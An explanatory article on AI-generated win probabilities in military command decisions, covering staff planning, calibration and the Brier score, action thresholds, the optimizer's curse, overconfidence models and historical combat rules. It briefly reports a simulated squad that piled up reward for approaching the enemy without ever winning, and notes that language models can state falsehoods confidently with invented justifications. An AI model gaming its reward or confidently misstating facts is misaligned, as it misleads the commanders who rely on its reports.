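# AI probability estimates in military command decisions: calibration, overconfidence and reliance

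## Probability estimates in command decisions and how they are scored

A win probability is the stated chance that a military operation or battle will meet a defined measure of success. Staffs have long given commanders such estimates, often in words ("good odds") rather than percentages. AI systems can now produce them too, by simulating a plan many times or comparing it with records of earlier fights. Whether a commander should give an estimate any weight depends on how closely earlier estimates from the same source matched events, and on how people use an estimate once they have it. Much of the vocabulary for describing that match comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters learn every day whether they were right, far more often than armies do.

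### How a staff arrives at a plan

Army staffs plan by a set routine. The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process, and Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists its seven steps: the headquarters receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, wargames them, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders. A course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff compares for a commander. To take a town across a river, for instance, a staff might consider crossing at the northern ford, crossing at the southern bridge, or landing helicopters behind the town.

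Alongside this work, intelligence officers study the ground and the enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a four-stage study that ends by identifying the courses of action most open to the enemy. The staff then wargames its own plans against those courses, working through each friendly action, the enemy's reaction and the friendly response. Few staffs have time to wargame a whole battle this way. One shortcut is the box method, which *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) takes from army field manuals. The staff isolates one place, such as the area where it expects the main engagement, and works through the critical events there.

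A staff can compare plans on speed, expected losses or simplicity and recommend one without estimating the probability that any of them will succeed. A win probability can enter at the wargaming step, when a simulation supplements the officers' work at the map. Ogîgău-Neamțiu describes combat simulations with random elements that run thousands of times and produce a range of casualties, durations and mission results. The share of runs that end in success is the plan's win probability within that model. The staff can use this figure as one criterion in comparing plans and report it in the briefing at which the commander decides. Once fighting starts, a system can recalculate it as reports come in.

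A plan's estimated chance of success also depends on what the enemy is expected to do. Suppose the northern crossing has a 90% chance of success if the enemy defends the bridge and a 40% chance if the enemy defends the ford. If the intelligence staff thinks the bridge defence is 70% likely, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If the staff thinks the two defences are equally likely, the figure drops to 65%, although the plan has not changed. Park and colleagues make the general point that an inaccurate prediction of the enemy's course of action carries through into the manoeuvre plan. A reader who sees only "75%" cannot tell how much of it depends on the intelligence estimate.

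The full process also requires a staff with enough time to carry it out. In the US Army, leaders of companies and smaller units follow a shorter sequence, sometimes in a few hours and with little help. Experienced commanders under pressure may skip the comparison of plans. The psychologist Gary Klein, whose work Ogîgău-Neamțiu summarises, found that they recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, think of a single course of action and imagine carrying it out. Such a commander has no rival plans to rank, so a win probability can only support the plan or cast doubt on it. Its absolute level therefore matters more than it would in a comparison of three plans, where an adviser that overrates all of them equally still ranks them correctly.

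### AI advisers

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a commander or staff an estimate or recommendation, which they may accept or reject. Official texts use the term "AI decision-support system". *Algorithms of war* (2023), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes such systems as tools that display, combine or analyse data and in some cases make recommendations or predictions. The term therefore covers both software that only makes a map clearer and software that proposes an attack, and many of these tools do not estimate the probability of winning.

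Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early systems relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning has since shifted much of the work from writing rules by hand to training on data. This makes a system's figures harder to check. An officer can read a rule and dispute it, but a trained system's figure depends on the cases in its training data and may be badly wrong when the current operation differs from them. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and those on which people use it. An enemy has good reason to cause such differences. Ogîgău-Neamțiu notes that a capable opponent studies how the other side analyses it and changes its habits.

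Some advisory tools rank plans without estimating their chance of success. Schubert and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency built one that places up to 16 platoons in 14 "boxes" on a map of Rådmansö, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The search starts from 256 of these and, with ten platoons, needs to simulate only about 4,500. It ranks arrangements higher when the friendly side loses little combat value and the enemy loses much. The losses come from US Army outcome tables, and the simulated battles leave out terrain and weather. The result shows which of the simulated arrangements does best in the model, but not how likely it is to work, so even the top-ranked plan could be a bad one.

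### Three percentages on one screen

A headquarters display might show similar-looking percentages beside a vehicle, a plan and an intelligence report, but each measures something different.

The figure beside the vehicle comes from a classifier, a program that sorts images or signals into categories. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017, applies such software to drone video. Ogîgău-Neamțiu puts its accuracy above 90% in good conditions and says it declines when conditions differ much from those in the training images. A score of 0.9 here describes only what an object is now, not whether a strike would hit it, whether the strike would be legal, or whether destroying it would bring the enemy closer to defeat. A raw score is also not necessarily a probability. Unless someone has checked it against outcomes, 0.9 may mean only that the program ranks "tank" well above "truck".

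The probability shown beside a plan is a forecast of an event that other people are trying to prevent. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data do not exist. A win probability usually combines the two, such as the flight of a shell and whether a battalion will hold its ground, and accurate ballistics cannot make up for a poor guess about the battalion. CSET also holds that a question such as "What will the enemy do?" carries some uncertainty that no system can remove.

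The entry beside the intelligence report is a rating of analytic confidence, which describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, not how probable the outcome is. Two staffs may both put the chance of a successful river crossing at 70%, one based on forty exercises on the same stretch of water and the other on a single prisoner's account of the defences. One new report should barely change the first estimate, but it could lower the second to 40% by evening. A commander who can wait for reconnaissance has much more reason to do so in the second case, but he couldn't know that from the 70% alone.

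*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a US Army Cyber Institute paper on a prototype planning tool, states that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to show uncertainty in tactical situations. A panel recorded by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2026) broadly agreed that people who use a broad definition of accuracy instead of a narrow one may over-trust AI systems and then leave themselves less time for decisions, including decisions on targets.

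### What counts as success

A win probability is meaningless until someone defines winning. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 reference guide for staffs, states that success depends on accurately describing the desired end state, the set of conditions the commander wants to exist afterwards. It also tells staffs to decide whether those conditions should last. For a river crossing, a staff might estimate an 85% chance of getting a company across by dawn, a 60% chance of getting it across and holding the far bank for two days, and a 45% chance of doing all that with fewer than fifty casualties. All three estimates can be sound, but a commander who mistakes the 85% for the chance of crossing and holding the bank will overestimate that chance by 25 percentage points.

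Somebody has to define success explicitly before a program can count wins, but the definition can be narrow. Corbett's prototype trains a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to attack another squad in a mock village. The program awards 5 points when the whole enemy unit is dead, which the paper labels success, and deducts 5 when the whole friendly squad is dead. Individual deaths change the score by smaller amounts, and each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy earns 0.002 of a point. Civilians and ground held do not affect the score. In training, the baseline version earned an average reward of 7.75 but killed no enemy soldiers. The points for closing in probably explain this, since over an episode of up to 5,000 steps they could add up to more than the 5 points for winning. The rising reward was therefore not a sign of a good plan, and Corbett reports that the squad never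 met the conditions for victory.

In real operations, it is also hard to establish what caused an outcome. The U.S. Army guide notes that a staff can easily link a bomb to a destroyed bridge, but has much more difficulty linking an operation to a change in people's behaviour or attitudes. The guide also says that a plan should be judged by how well it supports action when the unexpected happens, whether or not events follow the plan. This is sensible advice for planners, but it makes forecasts harder to score. If the commander abandons the northern crossing on the second morning and takes the town from the south, the staff can tell whether the 75% forecast came true only if it wrote down beforehand the outcome, the deadline, and how to treat the forecast if the plan changed.

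### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the operations they give a 70% chance of success will succeed. To check calibration, an analyst groups past forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with the share of forecasts in each group that came true. Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the record justifies. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that overconfidence is widespread among national security officials.

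An adviser can be well calibrated without being useful. If six in ten river crossings have succeeded, an adviser that answers 60% to every question about river crossings will be well calibrated but will not help a commander choose between a ford and a bridge. It lacks resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. The 60% is the base rate, or how often an outcome occurs in comparable past cases, and it is a useful benchmark for an adviser to beat. Someone must decide which past cases are comparable, such as all crossings or only those under artillery fire, and the rate may change with that choice.

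The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that takes in both qualities. It is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for operation i, and yᵢ is 1 if the operation succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always states 50% scores 0.25, because pᵢ and yᵢ always differ by 0.5, which squares to 0.25.

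Suppose an adviser gives each of ten operations a 90% chance of success, and six succeed. Each success adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the score is the average, 0.33. Had the adviser given 60% each time, the total would have been 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, for a score of 0.24. Even giving 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the 90% estimates.

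In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts, all stating pₖ, and let oₖ be the share of that group that succeeded. Let o be the share of all N operations that succeeded. Then:

- Reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)². This is the penalty for poor calibration. Despite the name, a large value is bad.
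- Resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)². This is the credit for telling cases apart.
- Uncertainty = o(1 − o). This depends only on the operations, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them succeed.

The table applies the split to the same ten operations and adds two advisers that do tell cases apart. Both sort the operations into five promising ones, of which four succeed, and five doubtful ones, of which two succeed.

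| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80% for the promising five, 40% for the doubtful five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 95% for the promising five, 70% for the doubtful five | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.256 |

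The last adviser scores slightly worse than a constant estimate of 50% would, but its estimates still separate more likely events from less likely ones. If its pattern of error is stable, a staff that kept records could learn to read its 95% as 80% and its 70% as 40%, and would then have the best forecasts in the table. For the adviser that gave 90% to everything, the staff could only read 90% as 60%, the base rate, which would still not show which events were more likely.

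The score also rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is p and a forecaster states q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Shading a figure upward to please a commander, or downward to avoid blame, therefore worsens the expected score. Comparing scores across different sets of operations requires care because the uncertainty term varies. If 95% of routine patrols return safely, an adviser that always gives 95% will score 0.0475 without any insight, while an adviser with real skill at judging hard assaults may score 0.20. A fair comparison sets each adviser's score against the score from always stating the base rate for the same operations.

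### One failure after a 70% forecast

Friedman describes a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and no one can tell which from the defeat alone. Even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of success, failure follows three times in ten.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was accurate. Suppose an observer thinks the true chance of success was equally likely to be 70%, as the general said, or only 50%. The probability of failure is 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. After the defeat, the observer should put the odds at 5 to 3 against the general's figure, which raises the probability that it was wrong from 50% to 62.5%. A victory would have shifted the observer slightly toward the general's figure.

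The remedy is to score many judgments together, and the number needed depends on how close the estimates are to 0% or 100%. If ten independent operations each truly had a 90% chance of success, six or fewer would succeed only about once in eighty such series, so ten cases are enough to cast doubt on the adviser in the worked example. If each had a 70% chance, five or fewer would succeed about 15% of the time, so ten cases would not show whether the estimates were too high. Friedman gives several reasons why national security officials rarely build up a long record: important events are rare, practitioners seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgments are often classified. Planning adds another reason, because a staff may estimate the chance of success for each of three courses of action, but the unit carries out only one, so the other two forecasts cannot be scored.

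### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An accurate estimate is useful only if people use it properly. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output, including following it when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Participants in the UNODA discussion treated over-trust and under-trust as parallel dangers. They saw a particular risk of under-trust in military hierarchies, where junior leaders may copy the attitude of peers and superiors instead of judging a system's capabilities for themselves.

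Applying either term requires some knowledge of how good the advice is. If the adviser that gives 90% to everything has been right only six times in ten, overruling it is not algorithm aversion, and accepting its figure is imprudent. The way a system presents its advice can make the quality even harder to judge. CSET warns that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which may make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

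### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence on AI win probabilities would be a long series of estimates that an AI adviser gave to serving commanders, with success defined beforehand and the result recorded afterwards. Almost no such evidence is public. Park and colleagues attribute the shortage of published detail and testing to military secrecy and commercial restrictions, and Corbett has yet to run the planned study with tactical leaders. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it lacks a real AI adviser, a serving commander or an actual battle. Decision theory can show when an accurate probability would help, but not whether a given probability is accurate. Analysts have tested combat models against past battles, where the result is certain but the modeller may already know it. Wargames and simulations cover battles that never took place. Case histories record what leaders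 did with the odds they received. Surveys measure how well officers and analysts judge probabilities unaided, experiments measure how people respond to machine advice, and tests of AI systems measure their calibration on questions with known answers. Operational records and field trials come closest to real use, but they seldom report a forecast together with its outcome. Official standards specify what forecasters should report, not how they perform in practice.

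## When an accurate probability helps a commander, in theory

A win probability is useful to a commander only when it could change a decision. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, shows when it could and how much harm a wrong probability can do.

### The action threshold

Suppose a commander can either attack or hold. Success would be worth G and failure would cost L, with holding counted as zero. If the attack has probability p of succeeding, its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

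p > L/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. When the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the threshold is 50%. When the loss is four times the gain, it is 80%. No adviser can work out G and L from data alone, because someone has to decide how to measure casualties, ground and time on a single scale.

Doctors and weather forecasters use the same rule. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives a threshold of the same form by weighing the harm of treating a healthy patient against the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. According to NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a user should pay for protection when the probability of the harmful event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss.

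Suppose the loss from a failed attack, L, is four times the gain from a successful one, G, and an adviser gives an attack a 90% chance of success. The commander expects to gain 0.9G − 0.1 × 4G = 0.5G, and attacks. If the true chance is 60%, the expected value is 0.6G − 0.4 × 4G = −G, so a commander who had no adviser and held by default would have done better on average.

The size of an error matters less than whether it moves the estimate across the threshold. If an adviser states 98% when the true probability is 88%, attacking is still the right decision. If it states 85% when the true probability is 75%, the error is also ten points, but it leads the commander to attack instead of hold, with an expected loss of 0.25G. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* makes the same point about medical predictions, where errors do the most harm close to the treatment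 threshold.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, extends the rule to a series of decisions. Treating the patients whom a model flags is better than treating nobody only if the share of flagged patients who have the condition exceeds the threshold. For a commander with an 80% threshold, following the adviser is better than never attacking only if more than 80% of the operations it rates at 80% or higher succeed, and better than always attacking only if fewer than 80% of those it rates lower would have succeeded. Hoessly adds that overestimates are most likely to make a model worse than doing nothing when the threshold lies above the base rate, as it would for attacks that risk heavy losses and have a modest past success rate.

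This test can rank advisers differently from the Brier score. The earlier adviser gave 95% to five promising operations, of which four succeeded, and 70% to five doubtful ones. Its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a constant 50%. But if L is three times G, the threshold is 75%, so a commander who follows this adviser attacks only in the five promising cases and gains 1.0G in total, while one who follows a constant 50% never attacks and gains nothing.

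The formula assumes that holding causes no loss, but it often does. If holding would cause a loss of H, because the enemy is digging in or a neighbouring unit is exposed, the threshold falls to (L − H)/(G + L). With L at four times G and H equal to G, it drops from 80% to 60%. A commander can therefore be right to attack at odds that look poor. Losses can also compound, since a battalion destroyed in one battle is unavailable for the next. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that the value of forecasts depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about such compounding.

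Often the commander can also wait and learn more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probability thresholds for doctors, between which further testing is worthwhile. The military counterpart of testing is reconnaissance. Suppose an attack has a 75% chance of success, just under an 80% threshold, and a patrol's report is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or 60%. At 90%, the commander would attack, with an expected gain of 0.5G. This would happen half the time, so the patrol is worth up to 0.25G. If the report could move the estimate only to 78% or 72%, the commander would hold either way and the patrol would be worth nothing for this decision.

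### Why the top-ranked plan disappoints

A staff that compares several plans usually presents the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this selection produces overestimates even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error raised it.

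Suppose ten plans each have a true 60% chance of success, and the estimates of those chances err independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of ten such estimates exceeds the truth by 1.54 standard deviations on average, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The top-ranked plan will therefore appear, on average, to have about a 75% chance. The table extends the example to other numbers of plans, each with a true 60% chance.

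| Plans compared | Average estimate for the top plan | Chance that the top estimate reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 68% | 7% |
| 10 | 75% | 21% |
| 30 | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | 85% | 90% |

A commander with an 80% threshold should reject every one of these plans, but an adviser with a hundred to choose from will nearly always offer one that seems to pass. An AI adviser makes this worse because it can generate more plans with little effort. The top score in the Swedish platoon program, picked from about 4,500 arrangements, could be inflated in the same way. Running more simulations doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 runs per plan, random variation contributes only about 1.5 points of error. Errors of ten points come from the model's assumptions, which are the same in every run.

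The proof compares the chosen plan, which has the highest estimate, with the best plan, which has the highest true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best plan's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen plan's averages zero or more.

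The effect weakens when the plans really differ, since the best one then tends to rank first on merit, but it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A simulation error had made some of their figures too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. For three plans with true chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, and the same ten-point errors, the corrected figures imply that the top-ranked plan is overrated by 5.4 points on average, where the original article implied 2.2. The staff would pick the best plan 73% of the time.

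Shared errors also reduce the effect. If every plan relies on the same estimate of enemy strength, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers all their probabilities together and gives none an advantage. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, the average excess for ten equal plans halves, to about 8 points. The shared mistake remains, however, and comparing the plans will not reveal it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards an average that the analyst sets beforehand, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage. When errors and true values both follow a normal distribution, the share of the distance from the average to keep is

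w = (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true chances of comparable plans average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation, then w is 0.5 and an estimate of 80% becomes 70%. If the standard deviation of the true chances is only 5 points, w is 0.2 and the 80% becomes 64%. A commander who chooses using these shrunken estimates will no longer be systematically disappointed, provided that the average and the variances are right.

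Ben-Haim asks where those inputs would come from. A company that runs hundreds of online experiments can estimate them from its own results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to such tests. A staff planning a river crossing may have only a handful of comparable cases. Even then, a rough correction is probably better than none, because leaving the estimates alone amounts to assuming they contain no error.

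### How many outcomes a check needs

A commander could avoid much of this trouble by checking the adviser's record. The number of outcomes required depends on how large an error the check should catch. A standard calculation fixes two risks in advance. The check should wrongly condemn a well-calibrated adviser no more than 5% of the time, allowing for errors in either direction, and it should catch a badly calibrated one 80% of the time. If the adviser states p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the number of forecasts needed is approximately

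n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

| Stated probability | True success rate | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 12 |
| 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 75% | 41 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 70% | 50% | 44 |
| 70% | 60% | 172 |

If an adviser is well calibrated, 24 forecasts at 90% should yield about 22 successes, and 18 or fewer would be evidence of poor calibration. Halving the error that the check must detect roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed. The formula uses a normal approximation, so the smallest numbers in the table are rough.

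These figures all hold only if the outcomes are independent. Operations in one campaign share an enemy, a season and the errors in the adviser's model, so their outcomes may be correlated. If forecasts come in groups of six and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, each forecast carries less information, and 84 forecasts are needed instead of 24.

### What war does to the record

*Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that finds the best threshold for action for a forecasting system of any quality, so the forecasts don't need to be calibrated. If a system habitually overstates the risk of frost, its user can learn to act at a higher figure. The method needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters can gather these in a season, but an AI adviser that supports one major operation a month would take two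 years to gather 24 and more than seven years to gather 86. By then its developers would probably have replaced the software.

The record would also contain no outcomes for the plans that the commander rejected, so nobody could check Hoessly's second condition, that operations rated below the threshold would succeed at a rate below the threshold. An adviser could underrate good plans for years without causing a visible failure. The plans that go ahead are the ones with the highest estimates, so the optimizer's curse inflates their figures. An adviser whose estimates were unbiased across all plans would therefore still look overconfident in the record. That record is the right one for deciding how far to trust the figure on a chosen plan, but it is a poor guide to how the adviser rates plans in general.

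Unlike the weather, an enemy can react to a forecast, so an adviser's good record can become a poor guide to its future accuracy. In the earlier river example, an opponent who works out that the adviser favours the northern ford will move troops there, and the chance of a successful crossing drops to 40% however well the adviser did last month.

Forecasts also change how much effort people make. A commander told that a plan has a 60% chance of success may add artillery and win, while one told 90% may send the reserve elsewhere and lose. Neither result shows that the figure was wrong for the original plan, so the staff has to record the forces and support that each forecast assumes. Telling the troops the figure may also affect their morale, which makes it even harder to separate the outcome from the forecast's influence on it.

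### Numbers under deep uncertainty

Some critics oppose giving a numerical probability at all. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) collects their arguments. James Mattis, a general who later became US secretary of defense, wrote in 2008 that no one can scientifically and accurately predict the outcome of a military action, and that suggesting otherwise contradicts history and the nature of war. Others worry that a percentage makes an arbitrary opinion look rigorous.

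The more technical objection depends on a distinction Friedman takes from decision science. Under risk, people know the probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not how likely each is. Under ignorance, they do not know all the outcomes. Analysts often use the term "deep uncertainty" when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the situation works. Purdue, reviewing *War and Chance*, objects that a probability calculation cannot include threats nobody knows about. A combat simulation with no minefield in it will not lower its win probability to account for mines, however many times it is run.

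Friedman replies that nobody can support a decision without believing it is likely enough to succeed that the expected gains exceed the expected losses. A commander who attacks when the loss from failure would be four times the gain from success is acting as if the chance of success were above 80%, whether or not anyone says so. If nobody could judge such chances, nobody could say that one plan was more likely to work than another, and a staff would have no reason to compare them. In Friedman's experiments with more than six hundred national security professionals, explicit probabilities made participants more cautious about risking lives and resources, which is relevant to the worry about false rigour.

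This reply is a strong answer to a refusal to estimate at all, but it does not show that a single precise figure is warranted. A decision to attack implies only that the commander puts the chance above the threshold. If the staff's reasonable estimates run from 85% to 95%, they all exceed an 80% threshold, and the exact number does not affect the decision. If they run from 60% to 95%, reporting "82%" hides the fact that the decision depends on which assumptions the commander accepts. A commander who must choose immediately still has to weigh those assumptions, and the result will function as a single probability. Friedman also acknowledges that no known method reliably projects the results of military operations, and that decision theory can make choices consistent with beliefs but provides no method for forming those beliefs.

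Ben-Haim offers a way of choosing that avoids probabilities for the errors. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. For a single plan, this robustness is

(estimate − minimum)/scale of error

Suppose plan A has an estimate of 90% with an error scale of 10 points, and plan B has 85% with a scale of 2 points. If the commander requires at least 80%, A scores 1.0 and B scores 2.5, so B is the safer choice despite its lower estimate. If the minimum rises to 84%, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so A is preferred. The method makes the commander's requirement explicit and penalises estimates with little evidence behind them. It still requires judgment, because someone has to decide that A's estimate could be five times as far out as B's. Ben-Haim notes that, under certain conditions, the more robust option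 is also more likely to succeed, even when nobody can calculate that likelihood.

### When overconfidence pays

The threshold argument implies that a commander should want an accurate figure, but in some models contestants who overrate themselves can beat those who do not. The best known of these models is in *The evolution of overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011), where two individuals may each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without losing anything. If both claim it, the stronger gets it and each loses c. Each sees the other's strength with some error and claims the resource if it believes itself stronger. An overconfident individual adds a fixed amount to its own strength when it makes this comparison.

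Natural selection then favours whichever level of confidence brings the greatest net benefit. In the simplest version, where the error in judging a rival takes one of two values, a wholly overconfident population is the only stable result once r exceeds 1.5 times c. With normally distributed errors, Johnson and Fowler found that r needs to be only about 0.7 times c. Below that threshold, selection favours underconfidence, and unbiased individuals do equally well only exactly at the threshold. Overconfident individuals benefit because they claim prizes that stronger but more cautious rivals leave alone, and do not abandon prizes they would have won. Rivals do not see or believe the inflated self-assessment, so bluffing plays no part. The favoured bias grows as opponents become harder to judge.

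The result depends on the rule for making claims. When both sides are sure to fight, an individual with probability p of winning expects to gain pr − c, where r is the value of the prize and c is the cost of fighting, so claiming is worthwhile if p exceeds c/r. If the prize is worth four times the cost, that threshold is 25%. But individuals in the model claim only when they think they are stronger, as if the threshold were always 50%. Overconfidence makes up for this rule, which is too cautious when prizes are large. A commander who knew the true odds and applied the 25% threshold would get the same benefit without the false belief, and could still hold back when the prize was smaller relative to the cost.

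Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, criticised such models partly on these lines, arguing that researchers must distinguish a bias in belief from a bias in the resulting behaviour. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, defended the idea with the example of a smoke alarm, which is set to go off too often because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creature able to estimate probabilities and consequences could simply act cautiously or boldly as required. They suggest that biased beliefs may have evolved because brains cannot track all those quantities, and a fixed bias is quicker and takes less effort. That defence does not extend to software that can simulate a plan thousands of times while the staff records the threshold separately. If an AI adviser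 built boldness into its probabilities, the commander would also be unable to see the adjustment and might add more.

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, applied the idea to war. They used an agent-based model, in which a computer simulates many separate actors interacting under fixed rules. The model starts with 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor when it decides whether to attack, but its true resources determine its chance of winning. It attacks the neighbour it is most likely to defeat, if it puts the chance above 50%, and the winner takes a province. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 under every combination of settings in their robustness tests, with an average of about 1.6.

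Overconfident states fought more often and tended to attack weak states that others were attacking at the same time. Many were destroyed, but a few won early victories that gave them the resources for later ones. The model measures which level of confidence spreads among the survivors, whereas a commander cares about the fate of one army. The robustness tests set the cost of fighting at zero, apart from the province that the loser gives up. When the researchers added costs for both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank and eventually disappeared. It also reversed when states were willing to attack at less than even odds. Weak states in the model cannot form defensive alliances, which would reduce the advantage further. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman think the bias now probably only hinders leaders from adjusting to the rising costs of war.

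## Combat models tested against past battles

Armies used equations, ratios and scoring systems to estimate the outcomes of battles long before AI advisers existed. Analysts have tested several of these methods against the historical record, and the results show how much of a battle's outcome such methods can predict. The same record would be an obvious source of training data for a newer system.

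### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with two equations. Let A and B be the numbers of attackers and defenders still fighting. Each attacker puts defenders out of action at rate a, and each defender puts attackers out of action at rate b. If everyone can fire at the enemy and switch targets when one falls, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

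Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If both sides fight to the end, the attackers win when aA² is larger than bB². The size of each force is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

Suppose 1,000 attackers meet 600 equally effective defenders. When the last defender falls, √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 attackers remain. If trenches make each defender 2.5 times as effective as an attacker, the attackers still win, but only 316 survive. If trenches make each defender 3 times as effective, the attackers lose and 163 defenders survive. The winner changes at about 2.8 times, and no staff can measure the effect of trenches that precisely before a battle.

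Few forces fight to the last soldier. If the 1,000 attackers in the equal case give up after losing 10%, the defenders will have lost 188 people, or 31%. Defenders willing to bear that loss would win despite being outnumbered. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of US Civil War battles, bases its probability of winning solely on each side's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its force. It finds that Lanchester-type equations have only limited applicability.

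### The three-to-one rule

According to a much older rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Its users disagree about what result this ratio should produce. In the US Army's version, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage has a 50% chance of success. In a version that the research organisation RAND documented in 1992, the two sides lose equal percentages of their forces at three to one if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. Under Lanchester's law, percentage losses are equal when aA² = bB², where A and B are the sizes of the two forces and a and b are the effectiveness of each soldier in them. This version therefore implies that each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker.

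The ratio also depends on where the staff measures it. Suppose 900 attackers face 600 defenders spread evenly over three sectors. The attackers can send 600 troops into the sector where they mean to break through and 150 into each of the others, which gives them a ratio of three to one in that sector but only 1.5 to one overall. The advantage lasts until the defender notices and moves reserves. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, found that whether a law for small fights also holds for a larger battle depends on how long information, decisions and manoeuvre take compared with the breakthrough.

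The rule's historical basis is unclear. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) examined a force-ratio table in a 1989 US Army staff college text. The table's title described the ratios as historical, but the text did not identify the history behind them.

The most extensive tests come from the Dupuy Institute, a research group that grew out of the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel. Its director, Christopher Lawrence, tested RAND's version of the 3:1 rule in *Comparing the RAND Version of the 3:1 Rule to Real-World Data* (2010). He took 98 division-level engagements with force ratios between 2.5 and 3.5 to one, and counted a case as fitting the rule if neither side's percentage losses were more than twice the other's. Only 19 fitted. In 71 of the others, the attackers' percentage losses were less than half the defenders'. The rule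 did better for attackers using Soviet doctrine, fitting about half of 14 cases, and Lawrence suspects that the rule came from Soviet experience in the Second World War. RAND had built it into a campaign model that also represented US attacks, where it would greatly exaggerate the attackers' losses.

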